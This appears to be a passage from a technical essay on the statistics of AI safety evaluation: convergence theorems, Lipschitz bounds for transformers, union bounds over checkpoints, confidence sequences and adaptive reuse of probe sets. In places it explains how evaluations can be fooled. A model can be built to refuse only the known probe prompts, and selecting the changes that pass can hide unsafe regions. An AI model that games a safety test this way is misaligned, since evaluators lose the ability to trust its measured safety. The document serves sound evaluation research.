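The function max(0, 1 − kx) is continuous and never increases as k grows, but it does not converge uniformly. It stays at 1 at x = 0 and falls to 0 everywhere else, so the limit isn't continuous. Removing the point 0 makes the limit continuous, but then the space is no longer compact.

A developer could satisfy the condition on direction by freezing a model and only adding to the list of prompts that the system refuses. Training may violate the condition because each update changes parameters that affect many prompts, so it may make responses to one prompt safer and responses to another less safe. An evaluator can refute the condition by finding one prompt for which the probability of an unsafe response clearly rises, but she can't confirm it for prompts she hasn't tested.

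### All but a small share of inputs

Egorov's theorem requires neither compactness nor continuity. It needs only a probability distribution over inputs, such as D, and functions that converge at almost every input (all inputs except a set of probability zero). Then, for any positive probability, such as 1%, one can exclude a set of inputs with at most that probability so that convergence is uniform on the rest.

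To prove this for a single threshold, let B_T be the set of inputs that are unsafe at checkpoint T or at any later one. As T grows, B_T can only shrink. An input that belongs to B_T for every T never becomes permanently safe, and by assumption such inputs have probability zero. The probability of B_T therefore falls to zero, so at some T it is below 1%. From that checkpoint on, every input outside B_T is safe. For full uniform convergence, one repeats this for stricter and stricter thresholds, setting aside smaller shares of the inputs so that the total is at most 1%. In the example where checkpoint k fails on inputs between 0 and 1/k, if we set aside the inputs below 0.01, all the others are safe from checkpoint 100 on.

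The conclusion requires no special structure in a language model. It holds if almost every input drawn from D eventually becomes safe and stays safe, even when inputs are token strings and even at temperature 0. The excluded inputs are rare under D, which reflects ordinary use, but they can include every prompt that an attacker would choose.

### The average

Suppose the losses L(k, x) converge to zero at almost every input, and some function g(x) with a finite average satisfies L(k, x) ≤ g(x) for every k. By the dominated convergence theorem, the average loss then also converges to zero. If the losses converge to something else, their average converges to the average of that limit. An unsafe probability is never above 1, so we can take g(x) = 1. Therefore, if the unsafe probability goes to zero at almost every input, the failure rate does too.

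For bounded losses this follows quickly from Egorov's theorem. The theorem lets us set aside 0.5% of inputs so that, from some checkpoint on, every other input has an unsafe probability below 1%. The inputs set aside add at most 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, because no probability exceeds 1, and the rest add less than 1 point. The failure rate is therefore below 1.5% from that checkpoint on. The same argument with smaller percentages gives a bound as low as we like.

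In the example of growing harm, where checkpoint k has loss k on inputs between 0 and 1/k, every cap g(x) must grow roughly like 1/x near 0. The average of 1/x between 0 and 1 is infinite, so the theorem doesn't apply. The average loss stays at 1 at every checkpoint.

This conclusion is the closest of the six to what an evaluator measures, since the failure rate is an average over D. But the theorem doesn't bound how quickly the failure rate falls. Suppose checkpoint k is unsafe on inputs between 0 and 1/log₂(k + 1). Every positive input eventually becomes safe and stays safe, and the failure rate falls to zero. It is 19% at checkpoint 40, 10% at 1,000 and 5% at 1,000,000, and it doesn't reach 1% until around checkpoint 10^30. If a slower-growing function replaces the logarithm, the failure rate falls even more slowly.

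### Why a thousand inputs are not every input

The Banach–Steinhaus and Osgood theorems assume a bound at every input, which testing a finite set of prompts can never establish. Adding more prompts doesn't bring the evaluator any closer to meeting this assumption, because some inputs always remain untested.

Linear functions can agree at many probes and still differ by any amount elsewhere. Suppose each input is a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear function multiplies each number by a coefficient and adds up the results. Requiring the function to return 0 at 1,000 probes imposes 1,000 equations on the 4,096 coefficients, so at least 3,096 coefficients remain free. Some nonzero linear functions therefore return 0 at every probe, and multiplying one of them by a million doesn't change the evaluator's results. Continuous functions are even less constrained, because they can have a tall, narrow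 spike between any two probes.

Real prompts are finite in number, so the largest of their separate caps works for all of them. This shared cap is useless in practice because the evaluator can't test enough prompts to find it. There are 10^5,000 possible 1,000-token prompts, and 1,000 probes cover only one part in 10^4,997 of them. At a trillion prompts per second, testing them all would take 10^4,988 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

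### When finitely many probes are enough

Finitely many probes do give a uniform bound when the evaluator knows enough about the functions in advance. Start with linear functions on the plane. Suppose every function in a family returns at most 1 in size at two probes, each of length 1, and the angle between the probes is t, which is at most 90 degrees. Then the norm of each function, meaning its largest output at any input of length 1, is at most

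1 / sin(t/2).

A linear function on the plane has two coefficients. The pairs of coefficients that satisfy both bounds fill a parallelogram, and the pair with the largest norm is at a corner, where the function returns exactly 1 or −1 at each probe. If the two signs agree, the norm is 1/cos(t/2). If they differ, the output changes by 2 over the distance between the probes, which is 2 sin(t/2), so the norm is 1/sin(t/2). For angles below 90 degrees, the corner with different signs gives the larger norm, and at 90 degrees the two norms are equal.

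| Angle between the probes | Largest possible norm |
|---|---|
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 60° | 2.00 |
| 30° | 3.86 |
| 10° | 11.5 |
| 1° | 115 |

Two probes that point in nearly the same direction barely test the direction perpendicular to them. This can magnify measurement error. If two probes are 10 degrees apart, an error of up to 0.1 at each can become an error of 1.15 in another direction.

In d dimensions the evaluator needs at least d probes, and d perpendicular probes give a norm of at most √d. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,096 probes and a bound of 64. These bounds depend only on the positions of the probes, so they hold for every member of the family, however large the family is.

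If the models are not linear, a Lipschitz constant can be used instead. Suppose inputs are points in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm). Every model in the family has Lipschitz constant 10, and the evaluator allows the output at an untested input to exceed the output at the nearest probe by at most 0.1. Each input must then lie within 0.1/10 = 0.01 of a probe. A probe at the centre of a cube with sides of 0.02 covers that cube, and 50 such cubes fit along each side, so a grid of 50^d probes covers every input. No layout can use fewer probes, since each one covers a volume of at most 0.02^d.

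The last column turns the question around and gives the allowance that the best grid of at most 1,000 probes can achieve.

| Dimensions | Probes for an allowance of 0.1 | Allowance with at most 1,000 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6,250,000 | 1 |
| 10 | about 10^17 | 5 |
| 4,096 | about 10^6,959 | 5 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so an allowance of 1 or more doesn't limit it. With this constant, a grid of 1,000 probes therefore gives no useful bound at untested inputs in four or more dimensions. An allowance of 0.1 is still large for a safety claim, because the unsafe probability at an untested input could be ten percentage points higher than at the nearest probe. Reducing the allowance to one percentage point takes 500^d probes in d dimensions. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the unsafe probability at each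 probe exactly. Bringing the upper bound on that probability down to 0.3% takes 1,000 responses to a single prompt, all of them safe.

### Measured and enforced Lipschitz constants

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and a transformer's Lipschitz constant is hard to control because of self-attention. In this step, the model updates each token's list of numbers using a weighted average over other tokens, and it computes the weights from products of the inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

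*Softmax*, the component of attention that turns scores into weights adding up to 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) reports measured values of 0.4995 in the language model Qwen3 and 0.4999 in GPT-2. Attention as a whole can still lack a single Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, because it multiplies the inputs by weights that depend on those inputs.

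Restricting the inputs to a bounded region restores a finite Lipschitz constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) says this restriction is not a significant limitation in practice, because the set of real inputs is finite and therefore bounded. The number of probes still depends on how large the constant is. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the bounds for self-attention grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured this growth in single attention layers and found that the local constant grew roughly like the fourth root of the sequence length on real text and like the square root on adversarial data. At those rates, going from 100 tokens to 10,000 multiplies the constant by about 3 on real text and by 10 on adversarial data. However, GPT-2 with its trained parameters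 behaved differently from a randomly initialised copy, so these rates may not carry over to a finished model.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, built the limit into training. They rescaled attention, replaced or removed components that have no Lipschitz constant, and constrained the weight matrices after every training step to limit how much each could amplify its input. They then combined the layers' limits into a bound for the whole model. Because the constraints hold throughout training, one bound covers every checkpoint of the run, which is the shared limit that equicontinuity requires. In their models with 145 million parameters, the constraints reduced accuracy at predicting held-out internet text.

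| Model | Proven Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tightest constraint | 10 | 21.2% |
| Looser constraint | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Loosest constraint, four times the training text | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% |

With a constant of 10^264, the grid formula requires 5 × 10^264 probes along a single axis. The true constant may be far smaller, because Newhouse and colleagues multiply worst cases from layer to layer, and there may be no single input that triggers all of them. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the 10^264 model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This suggests that the bound is loose, but an evaluator needs a proven constant to use the grid formula, and computing the exact one is computationally hard.

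Smaller models did better. A transformer with 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2.

Even a bound of 10 is weak for prompts. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs at the token position where they differ most, and they cap the size of each embedding at 1. Two prompts of equal length can therefore be up to 2 apart, whether they differ in one token or in all of them, and the bound allows the model's outputs to differ by up to 20. These outputs are scores for the next token, and changing the gap between two tokens' scores by 20 changes the odds between them by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. So the bound doesn't rule out that changing one word could turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

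Small changes in next-token probabilities can also add up over a response. If a small change to the prompt shifts the next-token distribution by at most 0.001 at each step, the chance that a 500-token response is unsafe can change by as much as 0.5.

The approach has gone much further with image classifiers. Brau and colleagues explain that if a network's scores have Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, and the top class's score exceeds the runner-up's by M, then no change to the image smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the label. With M = 3 and L = 1, that radius is about 2.1. The guarantee covers every image within the radius and takes one run of the network to compute, but it shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. *LipNeXt* (2026), which does not use attention, scaled such networks to billions of parameters, and performance was still improving with size. According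 to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older type of image model.

Newer designs partly limit how sensitive attention is to its inputs. The transformer in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to a single token's vector when the surrounding context stays fixed. With respect to the context, the theory guarantees only a finite constant that depends on the region of allowed inputs. The constant for the context is the relevant one for jailbreaks, because an attacker can rewrite the entire context.

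Researchers can also estimate a constant by sampling. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for the models in a ball around a starting model, using 100 sampled models and 1,000 pairs of inputs, because testing every model and pair isn't feasible. The largest ratio found this way is a lower bound on the true constant, but the covering argument needs an upper bound. An evaluator who spaces her grid using the sampled value assumes that no untested model or pair would give a larger ratio.

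## Bounding the failure rates of many models with one probe set

Sensitivity constants are hard to obtain for language models, but an evaluator doesn't need them if she only wants to bound each checkpoint's failure rate over D. She already has a bound of 0.3% for one checkpoint chosen in advance, after 1,000 clean responses. To cover 40 checkpoints at once, she needs to know that the developer made all of them without seeing the probe set or any results on it. The prompts are then a fresh random sample for every checkpoint, and she can treat the models as fixed and only the prompts and responses as random.

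### Clean runs by luck

Suppose 1,000 models each have a true failure rate of 1%, and an evaluator gives all of them the same 300 random prompts. Each model has a probability of 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, of showing no failures, so we should expect about 49 models to show none. For each of these models, the one-model formula gives a 95% upper bound of 0.994%, which is below the true failure rate.

The formula allows each model a 5% chance of a false bound, and here about 4.9% of the models have one. These are all the models with perfect scores and no others, so the bound is false for every model a developer would most like to release.

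The figure of 49 is an average over many possible tests. If the models fail independently, the number that pass will usually be close to 49. If they all fail on the same 1% of inputs, all 1,000 pass together in about one test in twenty, and none pass in the rest.

### The union bound

Let B₁ be the event that the bound for checkpoint 1 is false, B₂ the same for checkpoint 2, and so on. The chance that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both happen, so it is never more than the sum. Adding the other checkpoints one at a time gives the union bound:

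P(at least one bound is false) ≤ P(B₁) + P(B₂) + … + P(B₄₀)

If each bound has a 5% chance of error, the sum is 200%, which is useless. (If the 40 errors were independent, the chance that all the bounds are true would be 0.95^40, or about 13%.) But if the evaluator allows each bound only 5%/40 = 0.125%, the sum is 5%, and she has a simultaneous bound at 95% confidence. For a checkpoint with no failures, it is

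U = 1 − (0.05/40)^(1/1000) ≈ 0.67%

For k models and n clean responses, U is roughly ln(k/0.05)/n. U grows only logarithmically with k, so adding many models increases it relatively little.

| Models on the list | Bound after 1,000 clean responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.53% |
| 40 | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% |
| 10^100 | 21% |

The evaluator could use the row for 1,000 models if she tested each of the 40 checkpoints under 25 combinations of temperature and system prompt. She would need about 2,200 clean responses from each of the original 40 checkpoints to bring their bound back to 0.3%.

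The method also bounds the failure rate of a checkpoint that fails some probes. For two failures in 1,000 probes, the upper bound is 0.63% if the checkpoint is considered alone and 1.09% if all 40 checkpoints are bounded together.

The union bound holds no matter how the errors depend on one another, so the evaluator can reuse the same 1,000 prompts for every checkpoint. She can also pick a checkpoint after seeing all the results. All 40 bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the bound for the checkpoint she picks holds with at least that confidence.

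The shares don't have to be equal, as long as she fixes them before seeing results. If she knows the developer plans to release the final checkpoint, she might give it four of the five percentage points and divide the remaining point equally among the other 39. After clean runs, the bound is 0.32% for the final checkpoint and 0.82% for each of the others.

Many textbook formulas are much looser than this at low failure rates. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual error for k models chosen independently of n test points as a multiple of √(log(k)/n). A standard version, from Hoeffding's inequality, gives 6.1 percentage points for 40 models and 1,000 prompts. This is about nine times the bound from the exact calculation for runs with no failures, because the formula must also hold for models that fail half the time.

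### A list with no fixed end

A developer may keep saving checkpoints without knowing how many there will be. Equal shares don't work for an endless list, because any fixed share eventually adds up to more than 5%. The evaluator can use shrinking shares instead and give checkpoint k the share

0.05/(k(k + 1))

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the intermediate terms cancel, and the sum over the first m checkpoints is 0.05 × (1 − 1/(m + 1)), which is below 5% for every m.

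The 40th checkpoint gets a share of 0.05/1,640, or about 0.003%. If it has no failures on 1,000 prompts, its bound is about 1.0%. With the same result, the first checkpoint's bound would be 0.37% and the thousandth's 1.7%. The first five checkpoints get tighter bounds than they would with a fixed list of 40, but the rest get looser ones, which is a drawback if people will use the last checkpoint.

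The developer may even end the run because of a bad result, since the shares already cover every checkpoint it would have produced. (Results that change how later checkpoints are trained break the assumption of this section.)

### Testing in a fixed order

If the evaluator only wants to know which checkpoints meet a threshold, she can avoid dividing the 5% among them by testing them in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure. *PAC Reasoning* (2025) uses this method to decide when a low-compute model may answer in place of a high-compute one. The system sends a question to the low-compute model if an uncertainty score is below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the method lists candidates in advance, from most to least cautious, and computes for each an upper bound on the loss in quality that is valid for that cutoff alone. It stops at the first cutoff whose bound exceeds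 the tolerance and keeps the one before it. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, with a tolerance of 0.08, the average loss was 0.06 and the method saved more than 40% of the tokens.

For checkpoints, the evaluator writes down an order and a threshold before seeing any results. She then tests the checkpoints in that order, each at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first one whose bound is above the threshold, approving only the ones before it. The models and D, not the sample, determine which checkpoint is the first on her list with a true failure rate above the threshold. She can approve a bad checkpoint only if she approves this one, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. So with 95% confidence, every checkpoint she approved meets the threshold.

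At a threshold of 0.67%, this procedure allows each checkpoint up to two failures in 1,000 prompts, while the union bound over 40 checkpoints allows none. But the test ends at the first checkpoint with three or more failures, and she can't approve any checkpoint after it, even one with no failures. The order therefore matters a great deal, and she may well approve nothing if she starts with the earliest, least trained checkpoints.

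### Stopping early

So far the evaluator has committed to 1,000 prompts. Because human reviewers are expensive, she may prefer to watch the results come in and stop once the bound is low enough, but the one-model formula isn't valid if she does.

Suppose she wants a bound below 1%. The formula gives her one after 299 responses with no failures, 473 with one failure, or 628 with two. If she checks at each of these points and stops as soon as she gets the bound, she will get a false bound for a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% about 9.3% of the time instead of 5%. If she keeps sampling and checking with no limit, she is certain to get a false bound eventually.

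A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of bounds, one after each response, that all hold simultaneously at the stated confidence. For 95% confidence, this means P[∀n: R ≤ U(n)] ≥ 95%, where U(n) is the bound after n responses. The bounds hold simultaneously across sample sizes, just as simultaneous bounds for many models hold across models.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to keep a running score, which starts at 1. To test whether the failure rate could be 1% or more, the evaluator multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99 after each safe response and by 0.002/0.01 after each unsafe one. These factors compare how likely the outcome is at a failure rate of 0.2% and at a failure rate of 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is exactly 1:

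0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.002/0.01) = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1

If the true failure rate is above 1%, the average factor is below 1. The score therefore does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can stop as soon as the score reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Failures so far | Responses needed with one check, planned in advance | Responses needed when checking after every response |
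|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

To get a running bound, she repeats the calculation for every candidate rate, always comparing it with a rate one-fifth as large. After 1,000 clean responses, the running bound is 0.37%, compared with 0.30% for a sample size fixed in advance. To cover 40 checkpoints, she waits for a score of 800 instead of 20, and the running bound after 1,000 clean responses is 0.83%, compared with 0.67% for a fixed sample size. In both cases the running bound seems only modestly looser, and it lets her stop at any time.

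Statisticians call scores of this kind e-values. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses them to judge AI agents whose decisions have no answer key, such as a coding agent whose changes may or may not have increased user engagement. Cho and colleagues chose e-values because experimenters can decide when to stop based on the results so far, for example if an agent starts doing harm, and can combine the evidence however the agent's decisions depend on one another. They report that companies already use tests based on e-values to decide whether to release software.

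### Checkpoints that fail on the same prompts

The union bound covers the worst case, in which no two bounds are ever false at the same time. Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run are similar, so their bounds may well be false together. If two checkpoints are identical, the union bound should count them only once.

How much this helps depends on where the failures are. Suppose 40 checkpoints have nested failure regions, as in the shrinking example, so every input that is unsafe at one checkpoint was also unsafe at all earlier ones. Among the checkpoints with failure rates above 0.3%, the last has the smallest failure region, and the others' regions contain it. If any of these checkpoints has a clean run, the last one does too, and the chance that the last one does is below 5%. The evaluator can therefore use the 0.3% bound for every clean checkpoint at once, without any correction.

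In the moving example, the failure regions don't overlap. If 40 checkpoints each fail on a separate 0.3% of inputs, the chance that at least one shows no failures on the probe set is about 87%. At 0.67% each, the chance is about 4.9%, so the union bound is nearly tight.

Mania and colleagues measured how similar real models are by checking how often two image classifiers were both right or both wrong about the same image. They compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The average over all 2,145 pairs was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models were right about the same 27.8% of the images and wrong about the same 4.7%.

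They then asked how many models one could test on the same 50,000 images while keeping every accuracy estimate within one percentage point of the truth, with 95% confidence. The union bound allows 257,397 models, and accounting for the measured similarity allows about four times as many. In a separate experiment, they trained 320 networks with randomly chosen settings on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, and saved ten checkpoints of each. The 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy were also much more similar than chance would suggest.

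The bound depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so dividing that number by four lowers the bound modestly. If the 40 checkpoints counted as ten, the bound would fall from 0.67% to 0.53%. Even if they counted as one, it would fall only to 0.30%.

A bigger obstacle for safety tests is that two checkpoints that each fail on 0.3% of inputs agree on at least 99.4% of them, even if they never fail on the same input. An evaluator therefore learns almost nothing from a high rate of agreement between two very safe models. She would need to know how far their failures overlap, and if neither failed in testing, she has no failures to compare. Mania and colleagues' theorem also depends on agreement over the whole distribution, which she would have to estimate from a sample.

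They left open whether the similarity they found is specific to image classification. It may not hold for language models, since in the irrelevant-text experiment by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, the questions whose answers changed were largely different from one model to the next. I would not count on similarity between checkpoints unless somebody had measured it on actual unsafe responses.

### Infinitely many models

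Some claims cover too many models to list, such as every possible fine-tuned variant of a starting model. For one fixed model, the law of large numbers guarantees that the observed share of failures approaches the true failure rate as the number of random prompts grows. A *uniform* law of large numbers guarantees that the largest gap between observed and true rates across a whole family of models shrinks to zero. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses a strong version in which the speed of convergence must be the same for every distribution D.

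Some infinite families obey such a law. Let inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, drawn evenly, and let the family contain one model for every interval, unsafe on exactly that interval. A thousand random prompts cut the line into 1,001 gaps, and a model has a clean run only if its interval fits inside one of them. The chance that a given gap is longer than u is (1 − u)^1000. The union bound over the gaps then gives

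1 − (0.05/1001)^(1/1000) ≈ 0.99%

With 95% confidence, every model in this infinite family that passes all the probes has a failure rate of at most 0.99%. The calculation works because the models can produce only a limited number of failure patterns on the sample. An interval can contain none of the sampled prompts or any run of consecutive ones, so only 500,501 of the 2^1000 conceivable patterns are possible.

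The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this kind of limit. A family shatters a set of prompts if, for every way of marking some of them unsafe and the rest safe, it contains a model with exactly that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Intervals shatter any two different prompts. They can't shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two and misses the one in the middle, so their VC dimension is 2. (The definition assumes that each input is either safe or unsafe for a given model. For models that sample their responses, one can count the random seed as part of the input.)

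For a family with VC dimension d, the number of prompts that brings every observed failure rate within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, has the form

n ≥ C × (d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the family or on D. In other words, the error is roughly √(d/n) when d is large, and the evaluator needs many more prompts than d. In binary classification, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain, a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient for uniform convergence.

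Bounding every model's failure rate with one probe set is impractical for large neural networks if the family contains every possible setting of the parameters. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(16 billion) settings. Because this number is finite, the ordinary union bound applies, but lowering the bound on the failure rate to 0.3% would take about 3.7 trillion clean responses.

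For some very rich families, the required sample size depends on the distribution D, and no single size works for every D. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) proves this for a family used to study learning under constraints such as safety requirements. This is the same distinction between pointwise and uniform guarantees, applied to distributions instead of inputs.

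### A family that passes any finite test

Suppose that D gives each individual input probability zero, as when inputs are real numbers drawn uniformly from an interval. For every finite set of inputs F, let the family contain a model that is safe on F and unsafe everywhere else. Each of these models has a failure rate of 100%, because an input drawn from D lands in F with probability zero.

Any single model in the family is easy to catch. If the evaluator fixes a model first and then draws 1,000 random prompts, the model will almost surely fail on all of them. But whatever 1,000 prompts she draws, the family also contains the model whose F is exactly that list. That model passes all 1,000 prompts, yet its failure rate is 100%. Drawing a million prompts doesn't help, because the family contains a model for that list too.

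Each model's failure rate can be bounded separately, but no useful bound holds for all the models in the family at once, because the family shatters every finite set of prompts and so has infinite VC dimension.

The same thing happens with real prompts, although there are only finitely many. With 10^5,000 possible prompts and one model for each set of 1,000 prompts, the family has close to 10^5,000,000 members. The union bound then gives an upper limit on the failure rate that is indistinguishable from 100%.

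A developer who trains without seeing the probe set is extremely unlikely to produce the one model that passes it by refusing its prompts and answering everything else, but someone who has the set could easily write a program that does this.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) describes a family with the opposite problem, in which a model's observed error can be far higher than its true error. Each model takes a string of bits as input and errs only on its own training examples with every 0 and 1 swapped. With 40-bit strings and 1,000 training examples, every model's true error rate is below one in a billion. Yet for almost any sample of 1,000 strings, the family contains a model that gets all of them wrong, because it was trained on the swapped versions of those strings. The largest gap between observed and true error is therefore again close to 100%.

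Both families violate uniform convergence, which rules out large gaps between measured and true failure rates in either direction. An evaluator only needs protection against models that look safer than they are, and the family of mirror images contains none.

### Training data and the dispute over uniform convergence

Suppose the developer trained a model to refuse 1,000 harmful prompts, and it now refuses them all. The evaluator can't apply the 0.3% bound to this result, because training selected the model for refusing those prompts. It could be a member of the family that is safe only on them.

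Learning theorists face this problem when they try to explain why a network that fits its training data also does well on new data. The traditional solution is uniform convergence, which means showing that observed and true error are close for every model that training could have produced, and therefore for the one it did produce. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether uniform convergence is the right explanation.

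Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that uniform convergence isn't always necessary for learning. In binary classification, a problem is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. In a more general setting, they constructed problems that some algorithm can learn even though uniform convergence fails. In a trivial example, a family too complicated for uniform convergence gains one extra model that beats all the others on every input. The algorithm just picks that model, so it doesn't matter how badly the sample misjudges the rest. They also found nontrivial examples, and showed that a different condition, *stability*, characterises learnability in general. Roughly, an algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes how well its output performs. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, uniform convergence has to control the whole family, while stability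 concerns only the model that the algorithm selects.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, made a stronger objection. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with training sets of different sizes. The error on new digits fell as the training set grew, roughly as its size to the power −0.43. Two published bounds on the gap between training and true error *grew*, at least as fast as the size to the power 0.68. (With larger training batches the bounds behaved better.)

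They also proved that, in some cases, no refinement of the method can work. In their simplest example, each input has a few informative coordinates and very many that contain only noise. Training learns the right rule from the informative coordinates but also adds up the noise in the training examples. This stored noise has almost no effect on a new input, because the new input's noise is unrelated to it, so the classifier is nearly always right. But if the sign of the noise in the training examples is flipped, the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

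The flipped data set is exactly as probable as the original. So for a typical data set, some classifier trained on the flipped version misclassifies every point in the original, despite having almost no true error. A per-model bound with a 5% chance of error can exclude a different 5% of data sets for each classifier. A simultaneous bound has to exclude the same 5% for all classifiers, which is not enough, because nearly every data set has a classifier that misclassifies all of it. The uniform bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, even if the family contains only classifiers that training produces, all with true error below ε.

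Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different sizes. When they moved each training point onto the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point in the new data set. Yet its error on random new points kept falling with more training data.

They note that their result applies only to bounds on gaps in both directions and would not rule out a one-sided bound, although they know of no easy way to make the existing methods one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights.

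Negrea and colleagues replied that uniform convergence can still bound part of the gap. They replace the trained model with a *surrogate*, a similar model from a family where uniform convergence gives a useful bound, and split the gap into three parts: the difference in true error between the two models, the surrogate's own gap, and the difference in their training errors. Uniform convergence only has to bound the surrogate's gap. In the example with bit strings, the surrogate is the model obtained after replacing the first few bits of each training example with random bits. Replacing ten bits lowers its expected error on the mirror-image data from 100% to about 0.1%, and its error on new data stays tiny.

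This makes the method usable when someone can find a suitable surrogate, which is easier for constructed examples than for a language model. Uniform convergence still fails for the trained model itself, as the original argument claimed.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability yet fail to explain why a particular algorithm succeeds on a particular distribution. Learnability requires success on every distribution, but a real training run involves only one.

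*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that classical stability bounds can also be vacuous for large networks that fit their training data perfectly, and that we shouldn't expect one classical mechanism to explain every case. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite results on both sides and conclude that it is still unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical neural networks.

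*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) proves a new uniform bound that holds at once for every parameter setting within a chosen distance of the network's starting point, provided that small changes to the parameters have limited effects. The bound would cover every checkpoint of a training run that stayed within that distance. But even when the distance is zero and the bound covers only one model, it adds 43 percentage points to the training error for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence. Reducing that to 0.3 points takes about 40 million examples.

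The evaluator's 0.67% doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. She drew her prompts after the developer had made the models, so her family has 40 members, however many parameters each has. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly remark that validation sets, the held-out data developers use to compare models, can in some ways make any family effectively small. The dispute does matter if she wants to rely on the prompts used in safety training, or to cover every fine-tuned variant of a checkpoint. The union bound over the 40 checkpoints gives no limit on the failure rates of untested variants.

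## Choosing or training models with feedback from the probe set

The 0.67% bound for 40 checkpoints holds only if the developer made all of them without seeing the probe set or any results on it. But developers usually test models so they can act on the results. The evaluator reports how a checkpoint did, the developer changes the training data or drops a bad idea, and the evaluator tests the next checkpoint on the same 1,000 prompts. In *adaptive reuse*, the evaluator tests models on a probe set whose earlier results influenced how the developer made or chose them.

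### Where the errors come from

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that score well on a fixed benchmark. It traces false improvements to three sources: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and letting earlier results shape later candidates.

When a developer picks the best-scoring of several candidates, its score tends to overstate its true performance, a bias statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Suppose 40 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1% and fail independently of one another. Each fails on about ten of 1,000 prompts, but the lowest count among the 40 is typically about four. A developer who releases that checkpoint and publishes its score reports a failure rate of 0.4% instead of 1%.

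Testing many times gives the evaluator more chances to state a false bound. This error and the winner's curse would both occur even if she drew fresh prompts for every round, and the union bound accounts for both.

Correcting for the number of candidates does not cover candidates that depend on earlier results. Suppose a developer tests 39 separate changes to a model on the same 1,000 prompts and learns only whether each change had a clean run. Each change makes the model unsafe on 0.1% of inputs, with no overlap between changes. Each has a 37% chance of a clean run, so about 14 pass. The developer merges those 14 into checkpoint 40, which is unsafe on 1.4% of inputs. Checkpoint 40 is certain to have a clean run, because a change passes only if none of the prompts falls in its unsafe region. An evaluator who gave checkpoint 40 the 0.67% bound, which corrects for 40 candidates, would be wrong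 more than 99% of the time.

The union bound fails here, even though nobody cheated and keeping changes that pass is a sensible way to develop software. The bound treats the models as fixed and only the prompts as random, but with a different probe set, different changes would have passed and checkpoint 40 would have been a different model.

### Counting the possible histories

We can repair the bound by holding fixed everything about the developer that doesn't depend on the probe set, such as the methods, training data and random seeds. The probe set can then affect the next checkpoint only through the verdicts, so each possible list of earlier verdicts determines exactly one next checkpoint. In principle, someone could list all these checkpoints before the evaluator draws any prompts, so the union bound applies to them as it does to any fixed list of models.

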